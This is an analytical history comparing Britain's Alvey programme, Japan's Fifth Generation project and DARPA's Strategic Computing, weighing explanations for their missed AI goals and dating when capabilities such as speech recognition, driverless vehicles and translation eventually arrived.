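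Guy's team nevertheless judged Alvey good value for money, because benefits exceeded costs for the great majority of academic teams and about three-quarters of industrial ones. This is weaker evidence if the teams counted only their own costs. Suppose a company did £1 million of research and the government paid half. If the work was worth £600,000 to the company, the company would gain £100,000, but the project would have cost £400,000 more than it was worth to the company. Academic teams had all their costs paid, so almost any benefit would have looked worthwhile to them. Such projects might still have been good value if other people benefited too, but a survey of the participants would not show how much.

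The evaluators concluded that supporting pre-competitive research was necessary but not sufficient to make a whole industry more competitive. They thought the government should at least have dealt with skills shortages at the same time. Companies also needed their own technology strategies, closer contact with users and investors who were prepared to wait.

### What Alvey's projects delivered

The large demonstrators were supposed to bring the research closest to practical use. In July 1984 Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told the Commons that the speech-driven word processor and the mobile information project would not have gone ahead without Alvey (Hansard). If he was right, these were the sort of projects that justify public money. But Plessey gave up on the word processor in 1987. A company may decline to pay for research because the benefits will go to others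 or because it is unlikely to work, and a government that steps in has to tell these cases apart.

The benefits adviser project produced prototypes and research on turning legislation into logic programs, but not the machines in libraries and hypermarkets that its leader had hoped for. The networked-systems project, ANSA, was more influential because its ideas on how computers from different makers could work together contributed to international standards. That was a success for the collaboration, though it had little to do with machine intelligence.

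Some smaller Alvey projects were useful inside companies. ICL combined research from three of them into a method for taking a product from marketing to design, according to the *ICL Technical Journal* (1990). A count of new products would not include this kind of commercial use.

Brian Oakley, who had directed the Alvey programme, wrote in *Look Back in Alvey* that it had improved collaboration, trained skilled technologists and brought new techniques into industry, but had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He partly blamed Britain's high interest rates, which discouraged investment. Oakley had an interest in blaming the economy, but he had no reason to understate the number of successful products, so his admission is good evidence that there were few.

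Ostler, the official who had run IKBS, was harsher. He accepted that the programme had produced respectable research and better cooperation, but said the results it had publicly aimed for "have not materialized". In his view, Britain had less of a chip industry in 1990 than when Alvey began, and software engineers were no closer to development methods that industry could adopt. He saw no evidence that collaboration had helped companies take up new technology faster.

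Ostler also criticised one of Oakley's own purchases, an untried GEC computer called the Series 63, which the programme bought in bulk for its researchers purely because it was British. Oakley called this an expensive mistake, and it hurt the AI researchers more than the software engineers. Ostler complained that Oakley had never worked out how much money or time the mistake had wasted.

The government replaced Alvey with a smaller programme that had less than £60 million for three years, or about half Alvey's yearly rate of public spending. Its director, Timothy Walker, argued that if Alvey had reduced the barriers to collaboration, the job was done, and if it had not, there was no point in trying again. His argument leaves out the possibility that companies collaborated only while the government was paying half the cost. Ostler reported that few companies took up the industry department's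 money once it became scarcer and came with tighter conditions, which suggests that the subsidy had mattered.

### The workshop in Tokyo

ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate the Fifth Generation project at a workshop on 3 June 1992, during the conference where ICOT showed its final machines and programs. Fuchi, whose work they were judging, chaired the workshop. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the guests were leading scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, and the workshop was also meant to thank them.

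Twenty-one guests from abroad attended, and ten of them gave ten-minute talks. A MITI official then spoke about the ministry's plans to give the software away and about the technology's future. The meeting was closed so that people could speak freely. The Japanese participants, who included members of MITI's own evaluation group, were supposed to take the guests' comments into account in the final official report.

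Shapiro (1992), one of the speakers, described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the ministry to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the talks, and he allowed that the speakers' shared opinion might be sensible.

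Shapiro himself belonged to this group. ICOT's language GHC grew out of his work and Keith Clark's, and both men gave talks. Shapiro also proposed that ICOT pay about 50 outside research groups ¥10 million a year each to use its software. The ¥500 million total would have been about 7 per cent of the project's budget for the 1991 fiscal year, and the guests' own laboratories would have been natural candidates for the money.

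Other reviewers also had ties to the project. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, acknowledged that the ECRC, the European industrial laboratory he had led, had much in common with ICOT. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, recalled encouraging ICOT's planners to emphasise theorem proving, which became one of the project's best results.

The reviewers could still be right despite these ties, and few other people knew enough about parallel logic programming to judge the work. But praise from friends who want a project to continue is weak evidence, and their criticism is stronger evidence because it could have hurt their case.

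### Praise for the software, doubts about the machines

According to Shapiro, the speakers particularly admired GHC and the PIMOS operating system. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, also called the language elegant. He worked outside the field and had never dealt directly with ICOT, which makes his opinion useful but also made him less qualified to judge the technical details.

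David Warren of the University of Bristol disagreed about the language. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he argued that most users needed something closer to the original idea of logic programming, in which a program describes the problem. A KL1 program at best describes a method for solving it. The objection carries weight because Warren otherwise ranked ICOT's research with the best in the world.

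The reviewers had more doubts about the hardware. Most speakers thought it would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the investment in it a mistake. Warren pointed out that ordinary processors already matched or beat ICOT's PSI workstations at running logic programs. Clark noted that workstations costing $5,000 could run Prolog at a comparable speed and came with all the usual Unix software. He also asked whether ICOT had really needed to build five models of the parallel inference machine.

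Bibel gave the best defence of special hardware. He believed that a machine designed for logic would have an advantage over a general-purpose one built at the same time. But designing it took years, and general-purpose machines improved enough in the meantime to cancel that advantage. On this view, ICOT's machines might not have been worth building even if the idea behind them was right in principle.

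Clark thought ICOT's claims for its machines and language were true but unproven, and he wanted ICOT to test them by running KL1 on a standard parallel computer and comparing the results. He believed that sceptics around the world were looking for an excuse to call the project a failure, and that outsiders would accept the claims only if people with no connection to ICOT could repeat its experiments. That would require much better documentation in English.

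Almost everyone agreed that the software had little reach because it ran only on ICOT's own machines. Researchers in Europe, for example, had nothing to run PIMOS on. The applications worked well, but Michard was unimpressed. He thought other groups had done similar things on ordinary computers, so the demonstrations did not show what ICOT's system added. Shapiro similarly thought the applications had proved that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives, partly because the people who wrote them did not need them for their own work.

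Several reviewers also counted the project's influence abroad as an achievement. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credited the project with changing how European governments organised research, and named Alvey and ESPRIT as examples. The project did influence Europe, though Britain also had domestic reasons for Alvey. But this influence came from the plans Japan announced in 1981, before ICOT had built anything, so Europe would probably have reacted the same way if every machine had later failed.

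### Training and the spread of knowledge

Most of ICOT's researchers came from computer companies and returned to them after about three years. Warren considered this a handicap because ICOT could not choose most of its own staff and lost people just as they became experienced. Comparable laboratories abroad could keep theirs.

Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, took a more favourable view. They examined whether the usual reasons for joint research applied to ICOT. One reason, that companies can achieve more by combining their different skills, seems to have mattered less at ICOT than in earlier Japanese consortia, such as the one that developed chip technology in the 1970s. Borrowing researchers made sense because Japanese researchers rarely changed employers. A temporary institute was a good way to bring them together, and they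 took what they learned back to their companies. Odagiri and colleagues considered this spread of knowledge the project's most important benefit, but doubted that the project should be a model for others.

Both views can be right, since rotation may weaken a laboratory while helping the companies that send people to it. It is harder to say how much the companies gained. Ostler, who had worked at Fujitsu's laboratories in Tokyo, doubted that junior researchers had any influence on their companies' plans when they returned. Universities may have benefited more, since Uchida (1994) reported in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that about 30 researchers from the project moved to major universities between the 1991 and 1993 fiscal years.

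### The two-year follow-on project

MITI did continue the work, but on a much smaller scale:

| Fiscal year | Budget | Researchers at ICOT | Staff at companies under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | ¥7.2 billion | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |

The foreign guests may not deserve much credit for this decision. According to Uchida, who ran ICOT's research department, it was made in June 1992 and announced at the same conference. The workshop's programme already listed ICOT's activities after March 1993 as a topic, so officials may have decided before anyone spoke.

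The new project did what the reviewers had asked for. Its main task was to develop KLIC, the Unix version of KL1, and ICOT released the first version in November 1993. On a workstation with DEC's new Alpha processor, it ran 3.7 million inferences a second, at least six times the rate of one processor in the parallel inference machine. This largely confirmed Warren and Clark's view of special hardware.

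ICOT began giving away its software in August 1992, starting with 77 programs. By late 1994, people at about 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded some 12,000 files. These downloads show curiosity more than use, because many of the early programs ran only on a parallel inference machine. The teaching of parallel programming with KLIC at dozens of universities is stronger evidence of use.

Other results were harder to pass on. Uchida admitted that most of what ICOT had learned about writing parallel programs existed only in its researchers' heads. Quixote, ICOT's language for representing complex knowledge, had so many features that it was slow and unstable, and the team had to revise it. The follow-on project cut the number of research themes from more than 50 to seven.

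According to Uchida, MITI's high-level committee rated the results highly as academic work but found them so far from what the market needed that computer companies could not turn them into products within a few years. ICOT therefore aimed most of its efforts at universities, and its research centre was due to close in March 1995.

### Why newspapers were harsher

The reviewers compared the Fifth Generation project with other research laboratories, not with the machines that people had expected in 1981, as newspapers did. One reviewer, Bibel, chose to judge it as a scientist. He wrote that an economist would have to call the project "a total failure", because its economic impact was probably close to zero, but that this was the wrong way to judge basic research after only ten years.

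Bibel was right that some research takes decades to pay off. He was less convincing when he said the public had mistaken a broad vision for the project's final targets. JIPDEC had published vocabularies, speeds and accuracy figures for prototypes in 1990, and it was reasonable to read these as targets. Warren was fairer to the public, describing the original plan as "rather broad and fuzzy" with some apparently grandiose aims. The journalists' standard is therefore right for the planners' forecast but too harsh on ICOT's researchers, who took on a narrower job in 1982 and finished much of it.

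The research standard is also weak, because a large programme can hardly fail it. Any government that pays hundreds of capable people for ten years will get papers, trained engineers and new contacts. To show that the programme was worthwhile, a reviewer would need to compare it with another use of the same money and people. Warren came closest when he ranked ICOT's achievements alongside those of three other leading laboratories. But one of them, the ECRC, had only about 50 researchers, roughly half as many as ICOT, so matching its achievements did not clearly show that ICOT had used its resources well.

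The press treated Alvey more favourably, partly because the programme had set so few dated targets. *The Scientist* called it a model for collaboration and reported praise for its success in attracting top scientists back to Britain.

The lack of products counts against both programmes by either standard. Oakley, the British evaluators and MITI's committee all acknowledged it, and Gallaire was disappointed that even the computer makers had not benefited directly. He had never believed in the grand plan, but he had expected people to be using some of the technology by 1992. The reviewers' doubts about special hardware also hold by both standards, because the machines did not give researchers a lasting advantage or find a market.

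The theorem prover MGTP is the clearest success by both standards, because its solutions to open problems were good research and also a new capability. But theorem proving was not among the 1981 targets that had deadlines, and Bibel pressed for it only when ICOT was planning its final stage.

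## Explanations for the missed goals, compared across the programmes

Participants and historians have offered six main explanations for the missed AI goals. Most can account for DARPA's failure in computer vision, but fewer can also account for its success in speech recognition, which it funded in the same years and under the same budget pressure. According to Roland and Shiman, Carnegie Mellon was responsible for combining the results of eight contractors working on continuous speech and of eleven of the thirteen vision projects. Speech researchers reached their 1988 milestone early, while vision researchers fell short of all of theirs.

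The other programmes also help test these explanations. Japan kept the same plan and research director for ten years. Alvey is less useful because it set few dated goals for AI. Most of its evidence comes from the speech-driven word processor and the benefits adviser.

| Explanation | What it predicts in general | What it predicts for speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written knowledge did not scale | Small rule-based programs work and large ones stall | Success, because the programs learned from recordings |
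| Ordinary chips improved faster than planned | Special computers lose their advantage | Success, because faster computers were cheap |
| Planners bought speed when they lacked methods | Faster computers help only where a good method exists | Success, because a good method existed |
| The parts could not be joined | Parts work separately but fail together | Success in tests of speech alone, trouble in larger systems |
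| Money and management failed | Fields with the same sponsor suffer alike | Failure or delay |
| The targets were sales talk | Results fall short everywhere | Failure |

### Rules written by hand

Even the people who built and sold expert systems came to accept much of the first explanation. Feigenbaum conceded that the first generation was narrow, brittle and isolated. Hayes-Roth, whose company Teknowledge had a DARPA contract to build general tools, wrote in 1993 that existing knowledge-based methods had "no hope" of producing robust, general, human-like intelligence (both quoted in Roland and Shiman).

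MYCIN took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person-year. At that rate, DARPA's 30,000 rules would have taken about 1,260 person-years and JIPDEC's 20,000 about 840. These totals are probably too high, because MYCIN's builders were also inventing the method. John McDermott wrote XCON's first 250 rules in about three months, which is roughly 40 times as fast.

Upkeep was harder to speed up. If half of the rules changed every year, as they did in XCON, the owners of a 30,000-rule system would have to revise nearly 300 a week.

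The explanation fits the American and Japanese expert-system goals. DARPA cut its target to 10,000 rules, and ICOT never demonstrated a knowledge base of the planned size. It also fits the British companies that did well with a few hundred rules. But the evidence is indirect, because DARPA and ICOT gave up or changed direction before building a rule base as large as planned and seeing whether it failed.

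Computer vision fits this explanation only if "hand-written knowledge" includes the assumptions that programmers built into their software. Including them seems reasonable. The land vehicle's programmers assumed that a road's edge was a boundary between two colours, and that assumption failed when there were shadows, much as one of XCON's rules failed when an order was unusual.

Language understanding is an exception. Roland and Shiman rank it with speech as a success, even though people wrote the grammars and vocabularies for programs such as IRUS and PROTEUS. The subjects of these programs, such as naval ships or broken air compressors, were narrow enough for people to cover by hand.

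Speech recognition is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because the programs estimated most of what they needed from recordings and word counts. But speech researchers also had quiet recordings, a restrictive grammar and a shared test, and any of these might have helped. Speech recognition was not an easy field either, and not every project succeeded. Plessey gave up on its word processor in 1987, the year Carnegie Mellon reached 1,000 words. Plessey was aiming for 20,000 words, so the two results do not show which team had the better method.

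### How much faster ordinary chips became

In its plan, DARPA assumed that better circuits would make single-processor computers at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. For their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson later measured actual gains of about 25 per cent a year until 1986 and about 52 per cent a year from then until the early 2000s.

| Yearly gain | Speed after ten years |
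|---|---|
| 20 per cent (DARPA's lower figure) | 6 times |
| 30 per cent (DARPA's upper figure) | 14 times |
| 25 per cent for three years, then 52 per cent for seven (1983 to 1993) | 37 times |
| 52 per cent throughout | 66 times |

Processors therefore improved about three to six times as much over the decade as DARPA had assumed. The Prolog tests described earlier are consistent with this. The average score rose from 4 on a Sun workstation of about 1987 to 17 on one of 1990, or about 60 per cent a year, although the two machines ran different Prolog systems and some of the gain came from the software.

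DARPA's figure was defensible because it covered only circuits, and Hennessy and Patterson credit much of the later gain to simpler instructions and better-organised processors. The planners also expected more from some single-processor machines. They thought Lisp machines could eventually become about 50 times faster by conventional means, which would take 15 years at 30 per cent a year. Kahn was bolder still in his draft of May 1983. According to Roland and Shiman, he expected fast Lisp machines to go from 5 MIPS to 50 by 1986, a gain of about 115 per cent a year.

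Ordinary chips became faster than expected, which explains much of what happened to special-purpose hardware. This explanation fits Japan best, because general-purpose workstations overtook the processors in ICOT's machines. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story in which the reporter gave this as the main reason for the project's disappointing end. The reporter argued that ICOT's path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction. The explanation also fits the collapse of the American Lisp machine makers. When Carnegie Mellon put its third test vehicle, NavLab III, on the road, the researchers used a Sparc laptop that had nothing to do with Strategic Computing.

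Faster chips cannot explain why the AI programs failed, since they should have made those programs easier to run. The chips were also still far too slow for the largest tasks. A 1-MIPS Lisp machine of 1983 that became 37 times faster would have reached 37 MIPS by 1993, about the speed of the most powerful conventional computers when the programme began. DARPA had estimated that battle management needed 10 BIPS (10,000 MIPS), about 270 times as much. Even a machine that ran at 40 MIPS in 1983 would have reached only about 1.5 BIPS with the same speedup.

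In Britain, cheap computers helped more than they hurt. Companies ran their small expert systems on personal computers, and neither the word processor nor the benefits adviser depended on special hardware staying faster than ordinary machines.

### Faster machines without the methods

Planners in both Tokyo and Washington blamed slow computers for much of AI's limited progress. DARPA wrote that a lack of adequate hardware had "severely constrained" recent work on vision for navigation. Schwartz, who cut DARPA's spending on AI, instead blamed a lack of ideas among researchers. Salisbury (2020) similarly concludes in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that more computing power did not solve the problem.

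Faster computers can do little for programs that search through possible plans. If a planning program has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster gains only three steps. In the 1960s researchers wrote programs that moved coloured blocks around a table, but the same techniques failed to extend to rail cars in a freight yard, though many had expected them to. A larger computer could not fix this, because the method became unmanageable as the problem grew.

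Schwartz made a more general argument in a 1987 encyclopedia article, which Roland and Shiman quote. He wrote that AI had found no "unifying principles of self organization", meaning principles that would let a program organise its own knowledge in many fields. He thought expert systems worked because clever programmers had tailored them to narrow problems. If so, more money or faster processors would not be enough to produce a general tool for building them, and researchers might have to write many specialised programs.

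Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office before Schwartz, had similar doubts. According to Salisbury, he thought the goal of generic AI systems had been too ambitious from the start. A vision system developed for driving, for example, could not simply be moved to a factory.

Speech fits this explanation well, but hardware also mattered. The statistical method existed before Strategic Computing began and needed a lot of computation. Roland and Shiman credit computing power and ideas from linguistics as well as the statistics. By contrast, they found that vision responded least of all the AI fields to large increases in computing power.

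Japan's theorem prover, MGTP, supports the same view. Its researchers had a working method, so they could make good use of ICOT's parallel processors. ICOT also reached the lower limit of the 1981 speed target, but it did not produce the question-answering system for which the planners had wanted that speed. This is weaker evidence, because ICOT put little effort into most of the language goals.

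The American record does not fully refute the planners' faith in faster computers either. DARPA thought the land vehicle might eventually need a trillion operations a second. By 1987 it had dropped its plan to run three-dimensional vision at that speed in 1992, so nobody found out how the software of the time would have performed.

Much of the promised speed was also hard to use. In his May 1983 draft, Kahn explained that a programmer can divide most numerical calculations among processors in advance because their structure is regular. In symbolic work, such as reasoning with rules, the computer has to divide the task while running it, because each result affects what it must do next. Roland and Shiman go further and describe most such AI problems as inherently sequential. That seems too strong, at least for problems that split into many separate cases, given MGTP's speed-up of about 240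 times.

Alvey offers little evidence here. Its committee gave more money to chips than to AI, but it did so to help British chip makers, not because it expected faster chips to make programs intelligent.

### Parts that would not join

Roland and Shiman argue that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Connection meant that DARPA had to bring researchers and manufacturers together, make the chips, computers and programs work as one system, and get that system to people who would use it. A shortfall at any level of DARPA's pyramid could hold up the levels above.

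The best evidence for this is DARPA's attempt to buy a general-purpose expert system. The techniques already existed separately. Some programs could reason with uncertain facts, some could work backward from a goal, and some used a "blackboard", a shared store where several programs post partial results. DARPA paid two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to combine such abilities in tools that any project could use.

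Teknowledge's tool, ABE, was supposed to let programs in different languages exchange data and work on the same problem. It arrived late and incomplete. General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted software in C, but DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating ABE out of Lisp. After IntelliCorp's head of research, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987, the remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the company's tool, and nobody made the parts fit together.

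These were real failures of integration. Vision was different, because nobody had written a reliable vision program for the land vehicle's builders to connect. Roland and Shiman recognise the problem when they compare Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft, which had more than seven million parts. Apollo's engineers had the parts or knew how to make them, whereas DARPA's researchers still had to invent theirs. This concession weakens Roland and Shiman's main argument, because a missing part is enough to explain why the whole system failed.

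They also chose connection at the outset as both the theme of their history and the test of the programme's success. That makes it easy to describe almost any disappointment as a missing connection.

The successes do not fully fit Roland and Shiman's argument either. At Pearl Harbor, the Navy used the language program IRUS to query the expert system FRESH, so two kinds of AI software worked together. The Pilot's Associate had more trouble, since its five expert systems sometimes gave conflicting advice. Speech programs were mostly tested alone, so their success is compatible with the argument but does not confirm it. Carnegie Mellon's role is stronger evidence, because it had the job of combining results in both speech and vision, and the organisation of the work is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two fields.

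Japan's programme is the clearest evidence against blaming the missed goals on poor integration. ICOT connected its processors, operating system and applications through a single language, which replaced Prolog's search with committed choice. The parts worked together, but the project still had no translator, speech typewriter or large question-answering system. Alvey never planned to join its AI projects into one machine, and ANSA, which was about connecting different computers, was among its more influential demonstrators.

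### Money, managers and companies

Strategic Computing had many administrative problems. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA within months of one another in 1985. Five people ran the computing office between 1983 and June 1991, one of them for only about two months. DARPA had seven directors over the decade, including one acting director. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to set up a management system for the programme, none of which lasted long.

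Turnover damaged one of these attempts. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, wanted one contractor in each field to combine the other contractors' results and then help install them in the military applications. He left before the scheme was fully developed. Amarel disliked it and reorganised the work, and later managers never pursued Ohlander's idea consistently.

DARPA's budget was unstable too. According to Salisbury, Congress took $47.5 million from it at the end of 1985. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act then imposed automatic cuts across the government, and the Pentagon had to find half of the $11.7 billion reduction for 1986. President Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the department had to cut more.

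These cuts explain some delays and cancelled purchases, but they do not explain the pattern of results well. The speech programs reached 1,000 words by 1987, after the worst of the cuts and before Schwartz gave the field extra money. AI researchers had also started with more money than ever. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's yearly spending on the AI work Ohlander managed was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer feared there would be more money than scientists.

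This explanation fits Japan even less well. The Fifth Generation project received, by Ishikawa's figure, about 93 per cent of the government money that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted. Exchange rates make the comparison approximate, but MITI clearly did not leave the project short of money. Fuchi was also still in charge in 1992. Staff rotation and half-hearted participation by companies probably limited ICOT's commercial influence, but they do not explain why it abandoned most of the application targets so early.

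Watkins wrote in a newspaper story that Japan's ability to stay on course had become a liability. He saw the same danger in Japan's analogue system for high-definition television, which was reaching the market after two decades just as engineers were turning to digital designs. If frequent changes hurt the Americans and persistence hurt the Japanese, neither can be the general reason for missed AI goals.

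Money and company support matter most as explanations in Britain. The committee had wanted ten years of funding for IKBS, but the government paid for five. The word processor project ended when Plessey withdrew. But the benefits adviser project lasted long enough to produce prototypes, and its difficulty came from hundreds of pages of law as well as from its budget.

### Targets written to win money

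The most cynical explanation is that nobody believed the targets, and several people close to Strategic Computing came close to saying so. Peter Denning, a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought DARPA wanted to rebuild academic computing research and had to offer a programme that would succeed politically. At a 1985 conference, David Mizell called the programme "already a success" because "we've got the money". Roland and Shiman, who quote both men, suspected that the programme had always been "a triumph of packaging over substance".

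Other critics made a milder accusation against DARPA. Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist who campaigned against military uses of AI, wrote with colleagues in 1984 that the plan combined "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate", as Salisbury quotes them. If DARPA was naive, it may have sincerely believed its forecast.

There is good evidence that politics influenced the targets. Cooper wanted military uses and dates because he thought Congress would not pay without them, and Kelly raised the vision researchers' estimates by about a fifth. But an increase of that size cannot explain why no vision program came close to meeting the later milestones, so the researchers' own lower figures were probably too high as well.

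Two other facts count against deliberate deception. First, Kahn's internal draft of May 1983 was in some respects more demanding than the published plan. If DARPA's managers had privately expected much less than they promised, it should have been more modest. It required a larger vocabulary in noisy places and included a system, with no date given, that would identify military equipment a mile away with 90 per cent accuracy. This evidence is not conclusive, because a draft is also part of an argument for money. Second, speech researchers beat a target that came out of the same process, and it is unlikely that only the speech experts were sincere.

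The explanation that targets were set to attract support fits Japan's application targets somewhat better. ICOT started with a much narrower programme than JIPDEC had announced. The committee may have listed translation and speech mainly to attract support, but it could equally have sincerely planned more than the available staff could do. ICOT kept the speed target and reached its lower limit, so at least that target was not just advertising.

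Britain's Alvey programme won £200 million of public money with hardly any dated targets for AI. Such targets may still have been necessary in Washington, because Cooper had to persuade a Congress that wanted concrete results, while British ministers already had the industry's support.

### Fuchi's and Kahn's replies

In 1992, Fuchi complained that critics had first called the project reckless and then condemned it for missing its grand goals. But the two criticisms are consistent, because someone who thought the goals reckless in 1982 would have expected ICOT to miss them.

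Fuchi's better defence is that ICOT took on a smaller job than the 1981 report described. But he had led the basic theory group of the committee behind that report, so he was partly responsible for its promises.

In the newspaper story that Watkins reproduces, executives defended the project by saying it had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Hundreds is believable, given ICOT's staff rotation and its contracts with companies, but thousands is probably an exaggeration unless it includes everyone who used the software or attended a course.

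Kahn defended Strategic Computing on different grounds. He had seen it as a way to build what he called the technology base: researchers, tools and general knowledge that would lead to applications nobody could specify in advance. By this standard, the programme could succeed even if no vehicle ever drove itself across the country. He believed budget cuts in the 1970s had left American universities with more talent than they could use. One of his favourite projects, MOSIS, let university researchers send chip designs over a computer network and get working chips back within weeks.

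Roland and Shiman think events supported Kahn more than Cooper. The armed forces got planning applications because planning programs improved, but the vehicle failed because computer vision did not. Cooper's insistence on having a vehicle could not produce the missing research.

Kahn's reply is a persuasive description of how research works, but it is less useful as a defence of the forecasts, because almost any research programme adds something to a technology base. Kahn himself also promised, in his May 1983 draft, a parallel machine with 100 processors in 1985 and one with 1,000 in 1987. He later supplied the timelines for the published plan reluctantly, but Congress and the public had no way of knowing about his reluctance.

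### Overlapping cases and hindsight

Three programmes are too few to separate six explanations, especially since several can be true at once. The programmes were also not independent, because the American and British ones were both responses to Japan's, and all three relied on ideas from the same small group of American expert systems. A weakness in those ideas would have appeared in all three. Their similar failures are therefore weaker evidence than three failures with unrelated methods would have been.

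The comparison between speech and vision avoids some of these problems because both belonged to the same programme, but the tasks may not have been equally hard. A 1,000-word vocabulary with a strict grammar is a well-defined problem, while "complex terrain" might include almost anything. DARPA could have reversed the result by asking for natural conversation in a noisy room and a vehicle that followed one clean, empty road.

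Hindsight makes all six explanations look more obvious than they were. By 1992 ordinary workstations had beaten ICOT's processors, so it was easy to call special hardware a mistake. Explanations deserve more trust if they were stated before the results were known. In 1984, Brooks favoured microcomputers, the Defense Science Board worried about the cost of writing rules, and Chandrasekaran had doubts about faster machines. Salisbury reports that observers at the time also worried about the timetable, because one late breakthrough would delay every part of the plan that depended on it. In 1987, five years before the Fifth Generation project ended, Schwartz called it "misconceived from the beginning".

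Even these warnings should be read with caution, because people remember the critics who turned out to be right more than those who were wrong. Some warnings were also not predictions. Drew McDermott described an "AI Winter" but thought it unlikely.

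## When the promised capabilities arrived

Speech recognition reached DARPA's most ambitious target about a year late, while translation and the understanding of long texts took 25 years or more. Most of the systems that eventually worked came from outside the three programmes, so their dates are better evidence of how accurate the planners' forecasts were than of how well the original researchers did.

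### The scoring rule and the delays

A target counts as met in the year someone publicly showed a system that satisfied the plan's numerical conditions, either in a test or in service. The system could come from any country and did not have to be on sale. If the planners left out a condition such as an error rate, the table gives the measured result without a pass mark. The delay is the year of the result minus the year the target was due.

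DARPA set no separate dates for the 50 km journey or for driving at 60 km/h among moving obstacles. These rows use the dates of the vision milestones those capabilities depended on, which were 1990 for obstacles in complex terrain and 1992 for changing surroundings. The vehicle's computer is also dated 1992. "About" marks a date that rests on judgement because the target had no clear test.

| Target | Due | First system to meet it | Result | Delay |
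|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech from any speaker, 10,000 words | 1992 | Several 20,000-word programs, 1993 | 11.7 per cent of words wrong at best, on newspaper text read aloud | 1 year |
| 50 km across country | 1990 | Stanley, a Stanford University robot car, 2005 | 212 km of desert in just under 7 hours, on a supplied route | 15 years |
| 60 km/h among moving obstacles | 1992 | Waymo's driverless taxis, 2020 | Public service on roads with limits up to 72 km/h | 28 years |
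| Translation, 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy | 1990 | Google's neural network, 2016 | Close to human scores from English to Spanish, weaker from Chinese to English | About 26 years |
| Conversation about a planning task | 1990 | TRAINS-95, a University of Rochester program, 1995 | Most native English speakers could use it with almost no training | About 5 years |
| Understanding streams of text | 1993 | Large language models, 2023 | No test matching DARPA's description | About 30 years |
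| 1 trillion operations a second, any machine | 1990 | ASCI Red, an American supercomputer, 1996 | Just over 1 trillion on a standard test | 6 years |
| The same speed within the land vehicle's limits | 1992 | A desktop computer with a fast graphics card, 2008 | Rated at 1 trillion | 16 years |

### Speech, and a ten-year difference over pauses

The speech result comes from tests that DARPA, then called ARPA, sponsored in November 1993. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, describes how ten people each read 20 sentences of newspaper text. The programs used a standard statistical grammar of 20,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 11.7 to 19.0 per cent. LIMSI, a French laboratory that had volunteered for the tests, had the lowest error rate, but its lead over a Cambridge University program was not statistically significant.

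Three of the ten readers had much higher error rates than the others. They spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, compared with roughly 115 to 145 for the other seven. With so few readers, a few fast speakers could change the average error rate considerably, so 11.7 per cent is a rough estimate of how the best program would have done with the public.

DARPA's milestone also required natural grammar and moderate noise. Newspaper sentences have natural grammar, but people do not usually talk that way. When journalists made up their own sentences, a program from the American contractor BBN had an error rate of 19.1 per cent. In a separate noise test, another program got 8.5 per cent of words wrong in a computer room with a microphone on a stand. In a room full of package-sorting machinery, its error rates on two microphones were 17.4 and 28.8 per cent. The noise test probably used easier sentences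 than the main test, because its program made fewer errors with a microphone close to the mouth than the main test's winner did. A commander would have found these programs frustrating, but the milestone did not specify an error rate, so 1993 is a fair date for it.

JIPDEC wanted Japan's speech typewriter to have a vocabulary of about 10,000 words by 1990, but did not specify whether the user could speak without pausing. The date this capability arrived depends heavily on that condition.

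If systems that need a pause between words count, the vocabulary target was met early. In 1987, three years before JIPDEC's date, the American company Kurzweil introduced a recogniser with 20,000 words. IBM demonstrated an experimental desktop system with an equally large vocabulary. According to Tech Monitor, its vocabulary covered 97 per cent of the words a businessperson was likely to use, but the user had to train it for 20 minutes and pause briefly after each word.

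If the typewriter had to accept normal speech, it was late. Speech Technology Magazine reported after an exhibition in October 1996 that dictation systems had generally needed pauses between words until then, and that systems for continuous speech were just beginning to appear. *The Verdict is in for Continuous Speech*, in the same magazine, welcomed two of them, Dragon NaturallySpeaking and IBM's ViaVoice, which went on sale in 1997. The target was met three years early or seven years late, depending on whether it required normal speech. The stricter reading is closer to what most people would expect of a machine that types from speech, but JIPDEC's wording allows both.

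### Across the desert, then into traffic

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a race, the Grand Challenge. It was a much better test than the demonstrations of the 1980s because the teams did not know the course until two hours before the start, and nobody could help the vehicles once they set off.

In March 2004, 15 vehicles started a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and none completed more than 5 per cent of it, or about 11 km. In October 2005, five finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit, according to DARPA's *$2 million Prize awarded to Stanford Racing Team* (2005). Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that the car averaged 19.1 mph (31 km/h) and briefly reached 38 mph (61 km/h) on flat ground near the start.

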